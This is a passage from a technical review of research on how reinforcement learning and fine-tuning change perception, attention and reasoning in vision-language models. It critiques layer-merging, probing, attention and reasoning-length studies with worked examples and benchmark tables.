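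This supports the view that training on reasoning problems does little for perception in general. It is weaker evidence about diagrams, because skill in matching labels to lines, which the MathVerse problems require, could improve without affecting a test about objects in photographs. The gains in mathematics may also be inflated, since some of the starting scores in this study are implausibly low. For instance, InternVL3-8B starts at 3.1% on We-Math, which suggests that the checker failed to parse many of its answers.

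Wu and colleagues also had Claude check Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to 3,044 questions before and after training. Claude flagged perception errors in 857 responses from the starting model. It flagged 805, or 6% fewer, after the researchers trained the model on a mixture of perception and reasoning problems, and 781 when they trained it on perception first. These counts are easier to compare because Claude labelled all the responses. But Claude also saw the correct answers, so it may have flagged fewer responses after training because more of them reached the correct answer.

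In one of their examples, the model trained on the mixture assigned a side of length 73 to the wrong angle. It rechecked the image several times but repeated the mistake, which made the response longer without fixing the error. MM-Eureka gives an example in which a second look succeeded, so checking can work, but the two examples don't show how often it does.

### Larger and newer models

The error counts above all come from models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and may not apply to the strongest systems. In *Lost in Perception*, written descriptions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far less than they helped most of the open models, so perception was a much smaller obstacle for it on those geometry problems.

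At the start of 2026, models still did much worse than adults on harder visual tests. On *BabyVision*, a benchmark of basic visual skills published that January, the best model scored 49.7% and adults averaged 94.1%. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so that score is a baseline for comparison and a poor guide to what current models can do.

Error counts for newer models will also depend on how researchers define the categories. Suppose 50% of a model's errors are in perception, 10% are in reasoning, and 40% are failures to infer what a scene implies but does not show directly. Perception would account for 90% of the errors if researchers counted that last group as perception, but perception and reasoning would account for 50% each if they counted it as reasoning.

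## Which parts of the model change during training

When RLVR makes a model better at questions about images, the improvement could come from the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. Researchers can't tell which from the final answers, because a sharper encoding of the triangle and better use of the old encoding can both produce the answer 24. They have therefore compared the weights and internal vectors of models before and after training. Two studies from 2026 attribute the improvement mainly to the language model. Two others find that training the encoder matters, but their main evidence doesn't come from RLVR.

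### Three measures of visual reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared three families of released models called OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. Each started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and its developers published the weights from both stages. Li and colleagues scored every stage on three measures:

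- **Vision** is the share of general questions about pictures that the model answers correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black image in its place.
- **Alignment** is the share of mathematical questions about pictures that it answers correctly both with the picture and with a written description plus a black image.
- **Reasoning** is accuracy on the MATH subset, which has no images.

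The scores below are percentages for the starting model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning:

| Model family | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at both stages in every family, but the vision score fell during reinforcement learning in two of the three. Only the alignment score rose during that stage in all three families.

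These changes are small for so little data. Every score is a whole number, which suggests about 100 questions per measure. With that many questions, a single score would have a margin of error of up to ten points either way.

The measures also reflect abilities other than the ones they are named for. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the picture, and 20 of those also with a black image. Its vision score is the difference, 40. If training raises these counts to 65 and 28, the score drops to 37, although the model answers more questions correctly with the picture. The alignment score requires two correct answers to a mathematical problem, so better mathematics raises it even if the model reads images no better than before.

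Attention changed more consistently. In all three families, chain-of-thought tokens attended more to visual tokens after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, mostly in the later layers. This compares two models, so attention to the image could still fall as a single response gets longer.

### Finding where the language model handles images

To find out which layers of the language model use the image, Li and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a printed word or the number of objects. For the triangle problem, the second diagram could have the 10 next to BC instead of AB. They ran the starting model on one picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced its visual tokens with those from the other picture. If the swap changes the answer, the model was still using the visual tokens at that layer. If the answer stays the same, the model has probably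 already moved the information it needs from the image into other tokens, such as those of the question.

Li and colleagues divided the model's 28 layers into early, middle and late regions of ten, nine and nine layers, based on which layers different tasks depended on. Recognizing an object depended mostly on the early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects also needed the middle ones. To test reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved mathematics problems in text, and skipping late layers hurt performance most. But late layers also prepare the choice of the next token, so skipping them might harm any task.

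In the same study, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both changed the weights of the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes from reinforcement learning followed fewer independent patterns than those from supervised fine-tuning. These measurements don't show what the model gained from the changes.

### Transplanting and freezing layers

Model merging tests this more directly. Li and colleagues copied regions of the reinforcement-learning model into the model from the supervised stage, without any further training. If a hybrid scores higher than the supervised model, the transplanted layers presumably carry some of the gain. Each cell gives the change in vision, alignment and reasoning, in percentage points:

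| Layers from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2, +2, −5 | +1, +10, +19 | −3, 0, +4 |
| Middle | −3, +3, +2 | −3, +6, −4 | 0, +4, +5 |
| Late | +1, +3, −5 | −3, +4, +4 | +2, +2, +3 |
| Early and middle | −2, +8, 0 | +1, +4, +4 | +1, +2, +3 |
| Early and late | −7, 0, −5 | −1, +11, +12 | +6, −5, +7 |
| Middle and late | −5, +4, +3 | −7, +5, +1 | +2, +3, +4 |
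| All | −5, +6, 0 | +6, +8, +2 | −5, +3, +7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the gains lie in the middle and late layers, the only combination that raises both alignment and reasoning in all three families. However, the early and middle layers together raise every score but one, which is unchanged. The largest effect in the table also contradicts the conclusion. In MMR1, transplanting the early layers alone raises reasoning from 60% to 79%, while the complete reinforcement-learning model reaches only 62%. Transplanted layers should not produce a larger gain than the full training did, so the hybrid may differ in something else, such as how often it finishes its answers. The table does support a role for the middle layers, since every combination that includes them improves alignment in all three families.

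To test whether a region has to change for the gains to appear, the researchers froze one region's weights in each training run. They repeated the reinforcement learning on OpenMMReasoner's supervised model at a small scale, with 2,000 steps and four responses per question. The last column is the average of the MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse scores.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Three benchmarks |
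|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 21% | 26% | 34.0% |
| After, nothing frozen | 33% | 29% | 34% | 33.3% |
| After, early layers frozen | 35% | 31% | 36% | 34.6% |
| After, middle layers frozen | 25% | 29% | 38% | 32.6% |
| After, late layers frozen | 30% | 27% | 34% | 33.2% |

The model still improved with its late layers frozen, according to Li and colleagues' own scores, although they say that freezing these layers eliminates the improvement. Reasoning rose by the full eight points and alignment by six of eight. Freezing the middle layers gave the highest reasoning score but also the clearest loss, with vision falling to 25%.

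Ordinary training also left the benchmark average slightly lower than before, so there was little improvement to eliminate. The starting model scored 26% on reasoning here and 78% in the merging experiment. The small run limited responses to 2,048 tokens. If the test had a similar limit, many answers may have been cut off, and part of the gain could come from shorter responses, much as Shan Yang found in text.

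The study gives good evidence that attention shifts but weak evidence about which layers produce the gains. It examines only regions inside the language model and does not separately test the vision encoder.

### What changes when a model learns to play games

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, tested the encoder and the language model separately. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four environments where the model sees an image, acts, and in most cases sees the result before acting again:

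- In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid seen from above without falling into holes.
- In EzPoints, it combines two number cards to make 12.
- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets.
- In Navigation, it searches for an object in simulated rooms.

The reward depended mainly on completing the task. After 150 training steps, success had risen from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake, from 2% to 81% in EzPoints and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban. A model can get better at a game without getting better at reading images, so the researchers also asked it simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a map had or which object was straight ahead. Accuracy on these questions rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games per environment brought no such improvement.

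The model did get better at perception in the ordinary sense of making correct statements about an image, but the paper's title refers to what happened inside the model. At 11 points during training, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to answer the same questions from the encoder's output and from two of the language model's 36 layers. The probes were small two-layer networks, which can detect more complex patterns than linear probes can.

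| Model and environment | Vision encoder, range during training | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9% | 80.6% → 91.7% | 80.6% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Sokoban | 20.7–23.6% | 47.9% → 63.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, FrozenLake | 70.6–74.4% | 78.9% → 85.0% | 88.9% → 91.7% |

The encoder's probe results fluctuated within a narrow range, with no trend. In EzPoints they stayed between 97.8% and 100%, so the card values were available from the start. The language model's probe results improved substantially, mostly early in training.

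In the Sokoban row, a probe could count the boxes before training 48% of the time from the middle of the language model, but only about 21% of the time from the encoder's output. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained more than the probe extracted. A flat result therefore doesn't prove that the encoder stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its vectors may have changed in ways their probes missed. They don't report whether the encoder's weights were frozen during training, which would by itself explain the flat result.

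Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting holes from 42.2% to 51.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its last layer rose from 88.9% to 91.7%. The gap between the two narrowed from about 47 points to 40, so the model still left much of the information available in that layer unused.

### Turning up attention to the image

Zhang and colleagues propose that the model improved partly because it attended more to the image. They divided the average attention to an image token by the average for all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means an equal share. During training, this ratio rose about 5%, from 0.340 to 0.358, while the ratio for text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660.

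To test whether more attention to image tokens would help by itself, the researchers changed the attention calculation in the untrained model. Each layer gives every available token a score s and converts the scores into weights that are proportional to e^s and add up to 1. They added a constant λ to the scores of all image tokens, which multiplies those tokens' weights by e^λ before rescaling. If the image tokens together had 20% of the attention, λ = 0.5 would raise their share to about 29%. The researchers chose λ by testing several values and applied it in the second half of the layers.

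| Tokens with added attention | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Image | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Text | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

Raising attention to the image increased accuracy by 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points, while raising attention to the text mostly reduced it. This supports a causal role for attention, because the weights and the visual tokens entering the language model stayed the same. The gains are small, however, amounting to nine more correct answers out of 180 on FrozenLake, two out of 180 on EzPoints and four out of 140 on Sokoban.

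The intervention also does not test the "where" in the paper's title. It adds the same constant for every image token, so it makes the model attend more to the whole picture without directing it to the holes or boxes.

In a second version, the researchers trained λ on questions about the images and kept the model's other weights frozen. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in FrozenLake rose from 42.2% to 53.3%, slightly more than with reinforcement learning. But this version can shift attention much further than reinforcement learning did. In Sokoban, it raised the image ratio from 0.411 to 0.632, compared with a rise of only about 0.018 during reinforcement learning. More attention to the image can clearly improve answers, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from such a small shift.

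### Evidence that the encoder can improve

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves the encoder itself. Its main experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of existing responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Many researchers count DPO as reinforcement learning, but it isn't RLVR, in which the model samples new answers during training and a program checks them.

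In one study, researchers joined Qwen2.5 language models to separate vision encoders and trained all the weights, including the encoder's. After a shared supervised stage on about 3.2 million examples, they trained one copy of each model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 20,000 pairs, and another with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the same pairs. They then detached the encoder and projector and trained a linear probe to classify images from ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the probe was 1.8 percentage points more accurate after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Probes that assigned each patch of an image to an object or surface also did better after DPO.

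The form of the training data may help explain this. In one pair, one response describes the curtains in an image as having a floral pattern, and the other describes them as white. Because of this difference, DPO favors changes that help the model tell the two descriptions apart. Song and colleagues found that the training signal reaching the encoder was more focused on the relevant part of the image with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

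A smaller experiment with GRPO trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps, using code designed for drawing boxes around objects. This code updates the encoder too.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Text and charts | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet probe on the encoder | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| Probe for labelling image regions | 33.7% | 35.5% |

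The automatically checked reward in this comparison was for a task whose answer is a location in the image, so the result is weaker evidence about rewards for answers such as the perimeter of a triangle. More importantly, the comparison has no scores from before training, so GRPO may have improved the encoder, or supervised fine-tuning may have damaged it.

The encoder's ImageNet score rose with more training pairs under DPO but not under supervised fine-tuning, which suggests a real improvement from DPO. In another test, the researchers froze each encoder and connected it to a new language model, so that only differences between the encoders could affect the result. The average over the 16 benchmarks was 52.4% with the original SigLIP 2 encoder, 54.6% with the encoder from supervised fine-tuning and 55.6% with the one from DPO. Both trained encoders had also been through the 3.2 million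 supervised examples, so only the 1.0-point difference between them separates DPO from supervised fine-tuning. For two other encoders, this difference was 1.0 and 1.3 points.

### When training the language model is not enough

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built the Turing Eye Test from images that people can read but that are hard to put into words. Its four sets contain words formed by the parts of a larger scene, distorted three-dimensional characters, patterns like the dots in colour blindness tests, and several Chinese characters fused into one. When shown a castle whose parts formed a hidden word, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "castle". Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 scored almost zero. Even with 32 attempts per image, none solved more than 5% of any set, though current models may do much better.

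Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used supervised fine-tuning for this experiment, not reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies on a single attempt:

| Parts trained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
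| Encoder and projector | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Everything | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

The language model received the correct answers during training and still learned almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the original visual tokens lacked the characters or carried them in a form the language model could not learn to read. The paper's theory attributes much of the failure to the projection from visual vectors into the language model's space. But training only the encoder, with the projector unchanged, still worked, so the original projector can transmit the characters if the encoder represents them suitably.

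The improvement did not carry over to similar tasks in different visual styles, which suggests that the encoder learned particular patterns rather than a general ability to find hidden shapes. Shrinking the images was enough to raise accuracy on the hidden words.

RLVR would have trouble producing the same improvement, because nearly every group of attempts would contain only wrong answers.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues used GRPO on OCR-VQA, a dataset of questions about text in images. Training only the encoder worked about as well as training the whole model, so changes to the encoder were sufficient there. The original tokens may still have contained the text, because a changed encoder can also make existing information easier to use. On OCR-VQA and two other ordinary datasets, supervised training converged similarly whichever parts of the model the researchers trained.

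### Whether the detail was already in the visual tokens

The results of the four studies are easier to reconcile if we group the tasks by what the visual tokens contained before training. In EzPoints, a probe could decode the card values from the encoder almost perfectly, so the encoder had little left to learn and any improvement had to come from the language model. In the Turing Eye Test, the characters were missing from the visual tokens or unreadable in them, and training the language model did not help.

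Charts resemble EzPoints. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* reports that probes recovered the positions of data points from the vision encoders with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate inside the language models. The questions in many common benchmarks are probably about details that the visual tokens already contain, which would explain why models also improve when the encoder is frozen.

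Part of perception takes place in the language model itself. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) used probes to separate the objects in an image and found that the information needed for this builds up over the first two thirds of the language model, then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much each visual vector reflects the surrounding parts of the image and found that the language model could largely compensate. So the model may still become better at perceiving images even if the encoder never changes.

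An experiment on spatial problems shows how much the form of the input can matter. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) applied GRPO to two Qwen3-VL models with the same problems as text, as plain images, and as images with text symbols added:

| Input | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.8% → 10.8% | 10.0% → 12.8% |
| Plain image | 1.4% → 0.8% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
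| Image with text symbols | 1.4% → 5.2% | 1.2% → 5.8% |

The smaller model began at 1.4% with both kinds of image, so a shortage of early successes can't be the whole explanation. The symbols probably put the positions into a form that the language model could learn to use. Without probes, however, the experiment can't show whether the plain images' tokens lacked the positions or the model failed to read them.

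The encoder improvements that Song and colleagues found are compatible with this. Their training could change the encoder, and its rewards often depended directly on visual details. Li and colleagues did not test the encoder separately, and the probes that Zhang and colleagues used were too weak to rule out a small improvement. No study here compares the same model before and after RLVR, with the encoder frozen in one run and trainable in another, on tasks sorted by what information the visual tokens already contain.

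A probe can quickly check whether the encoder captures the information a task needs, but only a success is informative. In Sokoban, a probe of the encoder did poorly, although much of the information was present later, in the language model. Fine-tuning only the language model on correct answers is a more demanding test. If that fails where training the encoder succeeds, as in the Turing Eye Test, RLVR is unlikely to help unless it can change the encoder and the model sometimes gets the answer right.

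## What longer reasoning does to the use of the image

Reasoning models usually write more before answering than their base models do, which mostly helps on text tasks. When the task includes an image, the visual tokens enter the input only once, at the start, so longer reasoning puts more text between them and the answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that long reasoning makes models worse at reporting what an image shows, while others found that it helps.

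### How written steps compete with the image

Attention weights add up to 1, so each token the model writes leaves less attention for earlier tokens. In the small game-playing model that Zhang and colleagues studied, an average text token got about eight times as much attention as an average image token. Suppose the same ratio holds for the triangle problem, with 400 image tokens and a question of 50 tokens. When the model starts writing, the image tokens get 400/(400 + 8 × 50) = 50% of the attention. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning they get 400/(400 + 8 × 1,050) ≈ 4.5%, and after 4,000 tokens about 1.2%.

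Longer reasoning alone causes this decline, but a model can counteract it. For example, if the next word must be a length from the diagram, the model can give much more weight to the visual tokens around the printed 10 for that step.

The other danger is that later steps build on an early misreading. Once the model has written "BC = 10", it can take the length from that sentence instead of the diagram. The algebra that follows is consistent with the false statement, so nothing in it looks wrong. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason a model's confidence in its own words is a poor guide to whether it has misread the image. They sampled eight short answers to each problem from small Qwen3.5 models. Weighting the answers by their token probabilities improved on a simple majority vote by at most 0.6 percentage points.

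### Reasoning models and their base models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight released reasoning models with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five benchmarks that mainly test perception, all the reasoning models hallucinated more than their base models. The researchers also grouped models by training method on four benchmarks. The base model did best, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, and models given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worst.

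The researchers also assembled RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception response | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | SFT, then RL | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | SFT, then RL | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
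| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |

The four models without supervised fine-tuning average 62% on perception, and the other two average about 57%. The four also write shorter responses, at 120 tokens compared with 175. The difference in perception scores disappears at 3 billion parameters, where the one model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scored 50.6%, and the two trained only with reinforcement learning scored 48.7% and 52.8%. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points.

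The models also differ in their training data, and Liu and colleagues describe their conclusions about training as observational. Wu and colleagues' controlled run suggests a smaller effect, since GRPO on reasoning problems changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception scores only slightly. The comparison with the base models also doesn't show whether training damaged the models' perception or whether writing out steps harms perception regardless of training.

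### Changing the length of the reasoning

To study length separately, Liu and colleagues made the same models reason for longer or shorter. They did this in three ways:

- **Budget forcing** limits the number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning.
- **Test-time scaling** interrupts the reasoning and appends "Wait", which makes the model continue.
- **Latent state steering** changes the model's internal vectors. The researchers average the vectors from long chains of thought and from short ones, and call the difference d. During a new response they add αd to the vectors in every layer, with α between −0.15 and 0.15. A higher α produces longer reasoning.

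Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy generally rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. Models benefited from longer chains on MathVista, which requires more reasoning, but did best with short or moderate ones on MMHal, a test of hallucination. In one example, a model correctly identified a grey wall when it reasoned for its normal length, but got it wrong when steered to reason for longer.

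Accuracy also dropped on both reasoning and perception when the researchers kept the markers around the chain of thought but removed its content. A model trained to reason before answering apparently needs some reasoning even for questions about what an image shows.

Steering may exaggerate the fall at the longest reasoning lengths. The unaltered model is at α = 0, in the middle of the range, so any damage from disturbing its vectors would also produce a peak there. The researchers report the same general trend with the other two methods, so such damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

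### The RH-AUC score

Because reasoning and perception often peak at different lengths, Liu and colleagues summarize the trade-off in a single number, RH-AUC. They test a model at several lengths and record its reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H at each. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R, and calculate the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

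Suppose a model scores 40% on reasoning and 60% on perception with short responses, 50% and 62% with medium ones, and 48% and 54% with long ones. Rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 turns these pairs into (0, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0). When the points are joined in order of reasoning score, the area under the line is 0.8 × (0.75 + 0)/2 + 0.2 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.40.

If each model is rescaled by its own lowest and highest scores, as in this example, RH-AUC does not reflect how good the model is. Perception scores of 30%, 31% and 27% would also give 0.40. The RH-Bench results are consistent with this, since ThinkLite-VL beats OpenVLThinker on both perception and reasoning but has a lower RH-AUC. The score can describe how a model responds to changes in reasoning length, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

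### Visual forgetting

To study the effect of length, Tian and colleagues stopped three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Early reasoning improved accuracy substantially, but later reasoning helped little and eventually lowered it. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy fell by more than two points from its peak, cancelling most of the earlier gain.

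They also counted how many of Vision-R1's errors stopping earlier could have prevented. Perception errors made up 55% of all errors, and the paper reports 32% as recoverable perception errors. It describes the 32% as a share of perception errors in one place, but states elsewhere that most perception errors were recoverable. The second statement fits the figure only if 32% is a share of all errors, which would make about 59% of perception errors recoverable.

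That figure overstates the harm from long reasoning, because an error counts as recoverable if the model answers correctly at any of the earlier stops. On a question with four options, four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time. The drop of about two points in accuracy is a better estimate of the harm, because it also accounts for the answers that later reasoning corrects.

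Tian and colleagues attribute the loss to "visual forgetting", a decline in the model's use of the image as its response gets longer. On one MathVerse problem, Vision-R1's attention to the visual tokens fell almost to zero. They tried two ways of restoring attention, each at four points in the reasoning. Visual replay inserts the image again, and a focus prompt inserts a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both immediately raised attention to the image and reduced the loss of accuracy late in the reasoning. Visual replay worked better, with final accuracy about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

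The replay result is stronger evidence than the attention curve, because the researchers changed the model's access to the image and the answers improved. But a gain of 1.5 points is small when more than half of the errors involve perception, so it doesn't support their claim that forgetting is the fundamental cause. The model probably makes many of its misreadings at the first look and repeats them at the next. Replay also adds many tokens to the input, and a control run with blank images would show whether the content of the image caused the gain.

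### From a false step to a false answer

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, checked descriptions of photographs for objects that were not there. When a model's chain of thought mentioned such an object, most final answers also contained a hallucination, but a noticeable share did not. Answers almost never contained invented objects if the chain of thought had none.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates in R1-Onevision-7B's reasoning and in its answers. While the model wrote its answer, less than 4% of its combined attention to the image and the reasoning went to the image. This fits the idea that the answer mostly restates the reasoning, including its mistakes.

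Neither result proves that false steps cause false answers, because a confusing photograph can lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Changing the reasoning is a better test. Fang and colleagues trained models to prefer correct answers and chains of thought that a stronger model had corrected. The share of Orsta-R1's descriptions that included an invented object fell from 40.7% to 35.3% with the full training, and to 37.3% without the part aimed only at the reasoning. The difference between those two results is six descriptions out of 300.

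Ma and colleagues separated reasoning steps that follow associations from steps that stay close to the image, and found that the associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of the others. For a picture of a kitchen, an associative step might be that someone is probably making tea, so there is a kettle on the stove. Part of the difference follows from the definition, since a step that goes beyond the picture is more likely to be false.

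But Ma and colleagues found the distinction useful. At steps that seemed associative, they lowered the probability of words whose support was spread thinly across the visual tokens. This cut the share of descriptions with invented objects by 30% without any training, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

### Checking the image again and again

Forgetting the image cannot explain every failure of long reasoning. Tan and colleagues tested models that can either answer briefly or think at length, with the same weights in both modes. On MathVision, the results differed by family and size:

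| Model | Brief answer | Thinking | Responses finished when thinking | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.3% | 14.0% | 46% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44.2% | 40.1% | 65% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | about 90% | 76.3% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 16.6% | 20.2% | 52% | 38.5% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24.2% | 36.5% | 69% | 52.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 33.9% | 49.9% | about 84% | 59.1% |

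Thinking lowered accuracy only in the two smallest Qwen models, and many of their responses never reached an answer. Qwen3.5-2B used up its limit of about 32,000 tokens on 32% of the problems and fell into a loop on another 4%. Measuring accuracy only on finished responses overstates the benefit of thinking, because models finish easy problems more often.

The image is part of the reason models fail to finish some problems. Tan and colleagues compared versions of the same 788 MathVerse problems. Qwen3.5-2B failed to finish 3.9% of them when all the information was in text and 13.6% when it was all in the image. At 4 billion parameters, the rates were 0.6% and 2.2%.

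In the unfinished responses, models kept rechecking crowded labels, small right-angle markers and fine grid lines. Each check used the same visual tokens, so it could not add detail missing from them. Raising the response limit to 80,000 tokens let most of these responses finish, but fewer than a quarter of them were correct.

Their remedy has the model answer briefly several times and think only if those answers don't settle the question. If the thinking seems likely to fail, a probe stops it and the model goes back to brief answers. This raised Qwen3.5-2B's score from 40.1% to 57.3%. A majority vote over eight brief answers reached 54.5%, so most of the improvement is possible without long reasoning.

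### Tasks that gain from thinking

Whether thinking helps depends on whether the model can turn the task into reliable written steps. In a 2026 benchmark of three-dimensional reasoning, models see objects made of 10 to 15 small blocks from two opposite sides. These are averages for twelve open models:

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the blocks | 29.2% | 20.2% |
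| Count the visible floors | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Decide whether the object fits in a container | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Count the different colours | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| Count the blocks of each colour | 0.7% | 1.0% |

A model can list colours or compare dimensions in words, but counting the blocks requires combining two views into one shape, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. The thinking runs had a limit of 1,024 tokens and a prompt that broke each task into steps, so they differed from the other runs in more than length. The tight limit is not the main problem, because the two largest models averaged 37% on the block count without thinking and about 20% with thinking, whether the limit was 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The researchers read 44 responses with wrong answers and found a misreading of the image in 42.

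*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) found more consistent benefits. Each question in the benchmark has four images as options. Level 1 asks for a missing or hidden part of a photograph. Level 2 presents a grid of pictures that follows one rule, such as an increasing number of objects, and asks for the missing picture. Level 3 combines several properties, such as colour and number.

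| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9% → 29.2% | 26.7% → 39.2% | 25.2% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2% → 28.2% | 24.1% → 37.2% | 23.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6% → 31.2% | 28.3% → 46.8% | 24.0% → 31.4% |
| GPT-5, low to high effort | 31.4% → 32.6% | 47.0% → 49.8% | 32.9% → 34.4% |

Thinking helped at every level except for MiMo-VL on Level 3, and it helped the open models most on Level 2. Level 2 tasks suit written reasoning because the model can note the colour or number in each picture and then look for the rule. The gains on Level 1 show that thinking can also help with perception, but without thinking the open models scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

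Thinking did not make up for properties that models could not see well. With thinking on, Qwen3-VL-30B solved 88% of the Level 2 grids where every picture in a row has the same colour, but only 23% of those where every picture has the same orientation. GPT-5 solved 96% and 22%. When asked about a single picture, GPT-5 named the colour correctly 98% of the time and the orientation only 50%.

### Why the attention findings seem to conflict

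Liu et al. and Fang et al. found that reasoning models attend less to the image than their non-reasoning base models. But Li et al. found that attention to the image was higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang et al. found that it rose slightly as one model learned to play games.

These findings are compatible because they describe changes from different starting points. Suppose the image gets 20% of the attention in a base model, 10% after supervised fine-tuning and 12% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raises attention to the image, but the final model still gives it less than the base model does. The image's share of attention can also fall from the first step of a response to the last, as Tian and colleagues observed.

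Supervised fine-tuning can't explain the image's low share of attention in models trained without it, such as MM-Eureka, but the length of their responses might. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought where its base model may answer immediately, and in the triangle calculation, 1,000 extra tokens reduced the image's share from 50% to 4.5% with no change in the weights. To separate the effects of training and length, researchers could give both models the same text and compare their attention at the same token. Ma and colleagues point out that fading attention to the image was a known problem in vision-language models before they were trained to reason.

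Attention weights show which tokens a layer draws on directly, but they don't show whether the model is using the image. Li and colleagues swapped visual tokens, and their results suggest that information from the image moves into other tokens across layers. A model that has correctly written "AB = 10" can also rely on that text instead of the diagram. Averaging attention over all layers can hide a single part of the model that attends to exactly the right label. High attention doesn't guarantee a correct reading either, since a model can attend to the 10 and still assign it to the wrong side.

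Experiments that change something and then check the answer are more informative. Examples are visual replay and Zhang and colleagues' direct increase in attention to the image. Another test would replace the diagram halfway through a response with one that has the 10 next to BC. If the answer changes, the model was still using the image. If it stays the same, the model may have lost the information from the image, or the response may already have contained everything needed to answer.

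## Training without the image, and tasks that require looking

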